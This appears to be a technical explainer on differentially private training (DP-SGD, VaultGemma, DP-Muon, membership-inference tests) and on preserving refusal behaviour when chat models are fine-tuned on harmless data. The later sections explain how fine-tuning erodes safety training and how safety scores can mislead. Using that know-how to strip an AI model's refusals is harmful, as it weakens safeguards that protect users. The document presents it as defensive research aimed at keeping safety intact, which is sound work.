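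Training with differential privacy can also change which activation function works best. *Exploring Machine Learning Privacy/Utility trade-off from a hyperparameters Lens* (Arous, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) replaced ReLU units with bounded ones, whose output can't rise above a fixed cap. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal coming into it, so capping signals also limits gradients, and clipping probably discards less. With this change, small private networks reached 96.02% accuracy on MNIST but only 44.42% on CIFAR-10. The paper presented these as the best results for DP-SGD without other changes to training. They are now useful mainly as evidence that an architecture tuned without privacy may be a poor choice for private training.

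### The privacy cost of tuning

Arous and colleagues used a different cap for each dataset. Choosing a setting by looking at private data leaks information, even if every training run is differentially private. Suppose a high learning rate gives the best model only when one unusual patient is in the data. Publishing the chosen learning rate then gives a clue that the patient was there.

In the simplest accounting, the ε values of the runs add up, so 20 runs at ε = 1 could give a total ε of 20. Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that the total can be much lower if the engineer draws the number of runs at random instead of fixing it in advance. Even then, the total ε may be two or three times that of a single run. If each run has ε = 2, the total would be 4 to 6, and the highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR would rise from 0.74% to between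 5.5% and 40%.

Many published values of ε leave out the privacy loss from choosing among several private runs. Gaponov and colleagues exclude it from theirs and describe this as common practice. Kim and Fan (2026), in *DP-Muon*, also report ε for a single run, and warn that choosing among runs adds to the privacy loss even when the data used to compare them is public.

An engineer can avoid the privacy loss from tuning on private data by tuning on similar public data. Papernot and Steinke cite earlier evidence that tuning an architecture without privacy and then training it with DP-SGD gives a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The public runs should therefore also use DP-SGD, with the same noise as the final run.

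### VaultGemma and private training since 2025

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, in 2025. Google Research's announcement described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

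The developers trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier Gemma model. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.614. Each sequence appeared in about four batches on average. The developers also shortened the sequences to save computation, which let them use larger batches.

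The large batch makes private training possible at this scale. The noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient is about C × 0.614/518,000. Across a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C, while the averaged gradient can be at most C long. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19C long, far longer than the gradient.

The model is much weaker than an ordinary one of similar size. The table gives benchmark scores in percent, with the older GPT-2 for comparison:

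| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe. The large drop on TriviaQA is what one would expect from Feldman's argument, since many facts appear in few documents and the privacy guarantee limits how much the model can learn from each sequence.

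To test for memorization, the developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model had some. This test detects only copied text, so it is less sensitive than LiRA or planted canaries.

The guarantee has gaps that the value of ε doesn't show. A long document can span several sequences, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate unit. For a sequence copied seven times, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which is too weak to mean much. The guarantee also covers only pretraining. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* reports that VaultGemma memorized canaries planted in its fine-tuning data. Private fine-tuning, in turn,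 doesn't protect the data used to pretrain an ordinary model.

As of December 2026, no larger open model trained from scratch with differential privacy appears to have followed. Several projects have instead applied differential privacy to fine-tuning, which needs far less computation. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a code-completion model fine-tuned on private code. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented JAX Privacy, the open-source Google library used to train VaultGemma, as a tool for companies that fine-tune Gemma models on their own data.

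### Private versions of Muon

Muon's success in ordinary training led several groups to combine it with DP-SGD in 2026. Kim and Fan fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn structured data into sentences and measured the loss on test data, where lower is better:

| Optimizer | ε ≈ 1 | ε ≈ 2 | ε ≈ 4 | ε ≈ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0.611 | 0.636 | 0.599 | 0.572 |
| DP-Adam | 0.571 | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.519 |
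| DP-Muon | 0.567 | 0.543 | 0.526 | 0.513 |

DP-Muon's loss was 0.6% to 1.4% lower than DP-Adam's. These figures come from one random seed, but DP-Muon had the lower loss at every ε. Kim and Fan also corrected for the bias that arises when noise passes through Muon's matrix step, but this lowered the loss by only about 0.0005 more. Raising ε from 1 to 8 lowered DP-Adam's loss by 9%, so the privacy budget affected the loss far more than the choice of optimizer did.

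The advantage doesn't hold at every batch size. Gaponov and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights from scratch on 600 million tokens. Without privacy, Muon was the best optimizer at every batch size. With ε = 8, it was best only at batch sizes up to 256 sequences, and DP-Adam had the lowest loss overall, at 6.33 compared with 6.51 for DP-Muon. The non-private Muon model reached 4.10 at a batch size of 1,024. The best private model gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 560, compared with about 1 in 60 for the non-private model. The training set had fewer than 600,000 sequences, too few to dilute the noise as VaultGemma's training did.

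Muon's update depends on the directions of the gradient matrix but not on its overall size. Clipping would therefore leave the update unchanged if it shrank every gradient in a batch by the same factor, but it shrinks real gradients by different factors, which can change those directions. Bhusal and colleagues reduced this distortion by averaging each record's gradient over the current model and a few recent versions before clipping it. On two text-generation tasks, their method scored higher than DP-Muon in every comparison with matched seeds, with the same privacy guarantee. It requires extra gradient calculations for each record, which increases training time and memory use.

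### Whether empirical defenses give a better bargain

Empirical defenses, such as regularization and the loss functions described earlier, lower leakage in tests but do not guarantee privacy. Researchers disagree about whether they are a better choice than differential privacy.

Jebreel and Sánchez make the strongest practical case for regularization and transfer learning as alternatives to DP-SGD. They consider a privacy budget meaningful only if ε is at most 1, and note that DP-SGD then lowers accuracy and requires a great deal of computation. Engineers already have reason to use regularization and transfer learning because both are good training practice. On CIFAR-10, combining the two cut average leakage and raised accuracy. The fine-tuning tests of the TRAP penalty also support this case, because differentially private training lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

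Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) counter in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that such averages hide the people most at risk. Their example is a "defense" that publishes whether one particular person is in the dataset and protects everyone else perfectly. It passes a standard test as long as the dataset is large. They also trained 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each picture separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4% of members on average but found the most vulnerable picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a ship on land.

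Training thousands of models takes too much computation for routine tests, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 mislabeled pictures, or other canaries suited to the defense, then trained 64 models and adapted the attack for each defense. Earlier tests had underestimated the leakage of the five defenses, which included HAMP and RelaxLoss, by about a factor of ten. HAMP, for example, replaces the model's output scores, a form of masking that earlier work had bypassed by using only the predicted labels.

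A well-tuned version of DP-SGD leaked less than each of the five empirical defenses at similar accuracy, and it needed about as much computation as the least demanding of them. Earlier comparisons favored empirical defenses partly because they used DP-SGD models with less than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the models in this test reached at least 88%.

The result from Aerni and colleagues supports clipping and a little noise as an empirical defense, but it doesn't show that a model can stay accurate under a meaningful formal guarantee. They reduced the noise so far that the formal limit became meaningless, and they write that accuracy above 91% on CIFAR-10 can require an ε above 100 million. They also studied the case where all the training data needs protection, which rules out the public pretraining that gave Jebreel and Sánchez their best results. Public pretraining can also make private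 training more accurate if the engineer then fine-tunes with DP-SGD.

Evidence so far suggests that ordinary regularization is a more efficient way to lower average leakage than differentially private training, but a low average does not show that unusual records are safe. An engineer can compare the two methods on a particular task by starting both from the same public model, planting the same canaries, and attacking each at equal accuracy. If an organization must promise every person in the data a limit on what any attacker could learn, only differentially private training with a small ε can support that promise.

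## Fine-tuning a language model without losing its safety training

A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own material, such as customer questions or math problems, usually wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests, but its training data contains no examples of refusals. Training optimizes only for the new answers, so nothing prevents the weights from changing in ways that make the model answer requests it used to refuse. This can happen even when every training example is harmless.

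### What ordinary settings can achieve

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested how much of this loss of safety comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, on harmless data, mainly Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers. By default, they used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of eight on each of two GPUs.

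They then sent each model 520 harmful requests and counted the answers that were not refusals. To check that the model still followed ordinary instructions, they used MT-Bench, a test in which another language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. They varied four settings:

- **Learning rate.** Lower rates led to fewer harmful responses. The researchers tried 0.00001 to 0.00005 on the larger model and rates as low as 0.00000002 on the smaller one.
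- **Batch size.** Larger batches, up to 256 examples on the larger model, also reduced harmful responses.
- **Gradient accumulation.** The training program combines the gradients from several batches before it changes the weights, which works like a larger batch but needs less memory. Accumulating over more batches, up to 20, helped too.
- **Epochs.** At a learning rate of 0.00005, harmful responses stayed common however long training ran. At 0.00002, they fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with longer training.

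The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, another set of general instructions. The moving average is a separate method, explained below.

| Recipe | Dolly, MT-Bench | Dolly, harmful responses | Alpaca, MT-Bench | Alpaca, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 4.46 | 15.96% | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Best settings found | 4.89 | 4.62% | 4.67 | 8.08% |
| Default settings plus safety examples | 4.30 | 4.81% | 4.97 | 9.81% |
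| Moving average of the weights | 4.33 | 2.70% | 5.38 | 3.08% |

Better settings for fine-tuning on Dolly cut the number of harmful responses from 83 to 24 out of 520, without any safety data. The tuned model became slightly worse at handling complex but harmless requests, scoring 74.8 compared with 80.5 under the default settings.

MT-Bench is a weak check on whether the model learned anything from Dolly, because a model that hardly changed would keep its original score. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an epoch of 900 steps at the lowest rate would move a weight by only about 0.00002. The scores are also noisy, as the paper gives both 3.88 and 4.46 in different places for the default recipe on Dolly.

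The fine-tuning data can matter as well as the settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on samples of ORCA, a set of instructions that includes reasoning problems, it gave harmful responses to at most 0.19% of the requests.

### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues explain their results with the **safety basin**, a region around the original weights in which the model keeps refusing. Peng and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024, and *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of changes (α, β) for which:

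S(θ + α d₁ + β d₂) ≤ threshold, with |α| ≤ ε₁ and |β| ≤ ε₂

Here θ stands for the original weights, d₁ and d₂ are random directions of length 1, and S is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. ε₁ and ε₂ limit how far the weights may move.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as constant inside the basin and collapsing abruptly at its edge, whereas ability usually declines gradually. An engineer who monitors only task performance may therefore get no warning. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random noise to the weights. With noise of standard deviation 0.004, the refusals had disappeared while the MT-Bench score was still declining slowly.

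Large or erratic training steps can move the weights out of the region where the model stays safe. A high learning rate makes the steps larger, and a small batch makes them noisier. Going from 16 to 256 examples per batch cuts the random error in the gradient to a quarter. Consistent with this explanation, models whose weights had moved further from their original values gave more harmful responses.

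But fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), refusals depend on a few directions in which the loss is sharply curved. The gradients of an unrelated task are at first nearly perpendicular to those directions, so early training looks safe, but the paper argues that gradient descent does not preserve this separation. A basin that is wide in random directions could therefore be narrow along the training path.

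### Averaging the weights

To keep the model near its starting point, Kim and colleagues maintained an exponential moving average of the weights during fine-tuning:

θ_avg,t = η × θ_avg,t−1 + (1 − η) × θ_t

Here θ_t is the weights after step t, and η sets how much of the previous average to keep. (Earlier formulas use η for the learning rate instead.) The average starts at the original weights.

On Dolly, 2.70% of responses were harmful with η = 0.25, compared with 10.19% with η = 0.01. Raising η to 0.4 reduced harmful responses to 0% but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29. Updating the average only every five or ten steps removed most of the benefit. The method also cut harmful responses on two other small chat models, from 63.46% to 3.08% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 1.54% on Phi-3-3B.

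The formula alone does not explain these gains. After five steps with η = 0.25, the latest weights make up 75% of the average and the original weights only 0.1%. If each training step started from the average instead, the only effect would be to make the steps 25% smaller. The benefit may depend on an implementation detail, so an engineer who copies the formula should check that it works.

A single mix at the end of training has a clearer link to the original model:

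θ_mixed = w × θ_original + (1 − w) × θ_fine-tuned

Kim and colleagues found that harmful responses fell as w rose to 0.5, while the MT-Bench score remained fairly steady. An engineer can try several values of w without retraining the model.

### Whether losing some safety is unavoidable

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyzed two ways of protecting safety. One adds safety examples to the training loss with a weight of λ. They proved that the resulting loss of ability on the new task is at most:

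λ × Σ (frequency of the prompt in the safety data) × (difference between the safe answer and the task answer)

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. If there are none, the limit is zero and the model loses nothing.

The other method keeps the weights within a distance r of the original model's weights. The safety loss can then rise by at most L × r, where L is that loss's maximum rate of change within that distance. In the experiments, this method limited learning of the new task more than adding safety examples did.

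The theorems give upper limits on the damage, so they cannot show that damage must occur. They also assume that the model can represent all the desired answers. In the experiments, "safety" meant a low loss on general instruction data, not the refusal of harmful requests.

The measurements of Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, are a more serious challenge to the view that better settings are enough. They fine-tuned three chat models on harmless math problems and database code, using the same learning rate as Kim and colleagues' default, 0.00002, and a larger batch of 64. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered:

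| Model and training data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B, math | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

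Much of the later damage looks avoidable. After five epochs, the Llama model scored 98.3% on the code task, so another 15 epochs could add at most 1.7 points. But the first five epochs had already raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 28.5%.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues trace the damage to a conflict between two gradients, one computed on the new task and one on an example of a refusal. A training step changes the safety loss by approximately:

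−(learning rate) × (safety gradient · task gradient)

If the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.2, 1), their dot product is −0.2, so a gradient descent step on the task raises the safety loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dot product was mostly negative for math and code.

The conflict is confined to a few directions. Ten directions captured 85% of the strength of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for the math gradient and 35% for the code gradient. An engineer can therefore remove the conflicting part of the task gradient without slowing training on the task much. In the example, this leaves (0.96, 0.19). To a first approximation, training with this gradient doesn't change the safety loss, and it lowers the task loss 96% as fast as the original gradient would.

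The method does this at each step, using a single refusal as its safety example. After five epochs on math or code, the Llama model answered none of the harmful requests. Its math accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper thus shows that training can largely avoid the conflict it documents.

In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) penalize changes in the model's answers more strongly when a batch of training data looks risky. They conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is "not fundamental", although most of their experiments used deliberately harmful data. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a Llama model changed its loss landscape by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general text, which suggests that much of the safety training survives. *When Safety Routing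 Breaks* (2026) attributes the lost refusals to a disrupted internal routing mechanism, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to restore.

An engineer who tunes the learning rate only for task accuracy will tend to choose a setting that weakens safety more. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks at rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate generally produced better task accuracy, but it weakened safety much more on most tasks. Even the lower rate substantially weakened safety in a Mistral model. Before fine-tuning, that model had answered 65.5% of harmful requests, compared with 12.75% and 9.5% for the other two.

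The evidence therefore shows that a low learning rate and large batches don't always preserve safety training, but it doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. This approach worked best on Llama models with strong initial refusals, and some tasks do more damage than others at the same settings.

### What the safety scores measure

Kim and colleagues' headline figures come from keyword matching, which counts a response as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot", "illegal", "As an AI" and "Hello!". A model could give full instructions for a crime and still be counted as safe if it added that the crime is illegal. The method can also count a refusal as unsafe. One response in the paper begins "You can't create and distribute fake news" and explains why, but contains none of the listed phrases.

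They also had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). On Dolly, the average fell from 1.594 under the default settings to 1.338 under the best ones, and to 1.024 with the moving average. Measured from the minimum score of 1, better settings reduced harm by 43% and the moving average reduced it by 96%. Better settings reduced harm by 71% when measured by keywords, so the gain from settings alone is smaller than the headline suggests.

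In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety score means little without evidence that the model learned its task and still writes sensibly. They fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, judged the responses.

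One task was to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. After a Qwen model with 4 billion weights was trained on this task, Llama Guard classified 48.7% of its responses as harmful, up from 27.0%. The model had started to answer harmful requests with single letters too, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. To catch such cases, the researchers recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a low probability to the text.

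The choice of test prompts can reverse a conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. After fine-tuning on math, a Llama model with 8 billion weights was safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another. Refusal rates and harmfulness scores also gave conflicting results, because a model can answer a risky question safely without refusing.

In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, which stopped after five epochs, harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. Zhang, Ma and colleagues saw it rise as the number of epochs increased from 5 to 20. The two studies also used different tasks, prompts and judges, and no rule about the number of epochs holds across both.

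Their test of SafeLoRA, which adjusts the added weights to preserve safety, shows why the task score matters. The table gives results for the Llama model with 8 billion weights on math:

| Version | Math accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest setting | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate setting | 67.8% | 3.2% |

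With the safest setting, the model learns very little math. The most accurate setting more than halves harmful responses while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The method did worse on other models and tasks, and in one case it lowered accuracy and raised harmfulness.

### Matching the optimizer to the pretrained model

Losing refusals during fine-tuning is one case of forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Liu and colleagues found that models forget less when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. This held for small GPT-2 models pretrained with either AdamW or Muon, and for fine-tuning on instructions, math and code. Models fine-tuned with SGD could learn the new tasks but forgot much more.

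Their explanation is that an update does damage to the extent that it changes a layer's response to the old data:

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²

Here ΔW is the change in a layer's weights and x is the layer's input when the model processes pretraining text. In models trained with AdamW, most entries of x tend to be near zero. If x = (2, 0, 0, 0), for example, AdamW changes all four weights by similar amounts, say 0.1 each, which shifts the output by 0.2. An update of the same length that changes only the first weight shifts it by 0.4. Models trained with Muon have denser inputs, so spreading the change across the weights, as AdamW does, no longer has that advantage.

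The same comparison casts doubt on LoRA as a remedy. When Liu and colleagues allowed low learning rates, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint of the GPT-2 models, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) also found similar forgetting from LoRA and full fine-tuning when both learned equally well. Kim and colleagues saw fewer harmful responses with LoRA (3.72%) than with default full fine-tuning, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss from LoRA fine-tuning on harmless math problems. LoRA may help mainly when it keeps the total change to the model small.

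Matching the optimizer is a sensible default, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it preserves safety training. They measured forgetting by the loss on web text, not by refusals.

Two further papers support a cautious learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that low rates partly reduce forgetting and that longer pretraining makes forgetting worse. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on forgetting per step that grows with the learning rate times the square root of the training loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate can double without raising that bound, so the rate should start low and increase as the loss falls.

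### Which settings to try, and what to test

Before training, the engineer should record the original model's task score, its responses to at least two sets of harmful prompts, and its responses to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. If the model already answers many harmful requests, a better-protected starting model may help more than any setting. The engineer should also fix the task score that the finished model must reach, so that every recipe faces the same requirement. Then:

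1. **Keep the pretraining optimizer**, or one from the same family. Most models pretrained with AdamW should stay with AdamW.
2. **Lower the learning rate** until the model only just reaches the required task score. This usually also reduces memorization of the fine-tuning data.
3. **Enlarge the batch or accumulate gradients**, and allow more epochs if learning slows.
4. **Save checkpoints often** and choose the earliest one that reaches the required score.
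5. **Mix in some of the original weights**, trying values of w from 0.1 to 0.5. The moving average is an alternative, but it requires another training run.
6. **Add a defense that uses safety examples** if harmful responses are still too common. Removing conflicting gradients needs only one refusal. Mixing in randomly chosen safety data is less reliable. In the *DataRx* experiments, one such dataset raised a Llama model's harmful responses from 20% to 59%, while another lowered them to 7.5%.

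After training, the engineer should repeat the original tests on several checkpoints with the same prompts and output settings:

- **Use a judge model as well as keywords**, and read a sample of the responses, especially where the two disagree.
- **Measure perplexity** on the responses to harmful prompts. If it has jumped, the safety scores are unreliable.
- **Check the harmless requests.** A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score.
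- **Repeat the run with another random seed** before trusting a small difference. On Kim and colleagues' 520 prompts, the gap between the best settings and the moving average was only ten responses.
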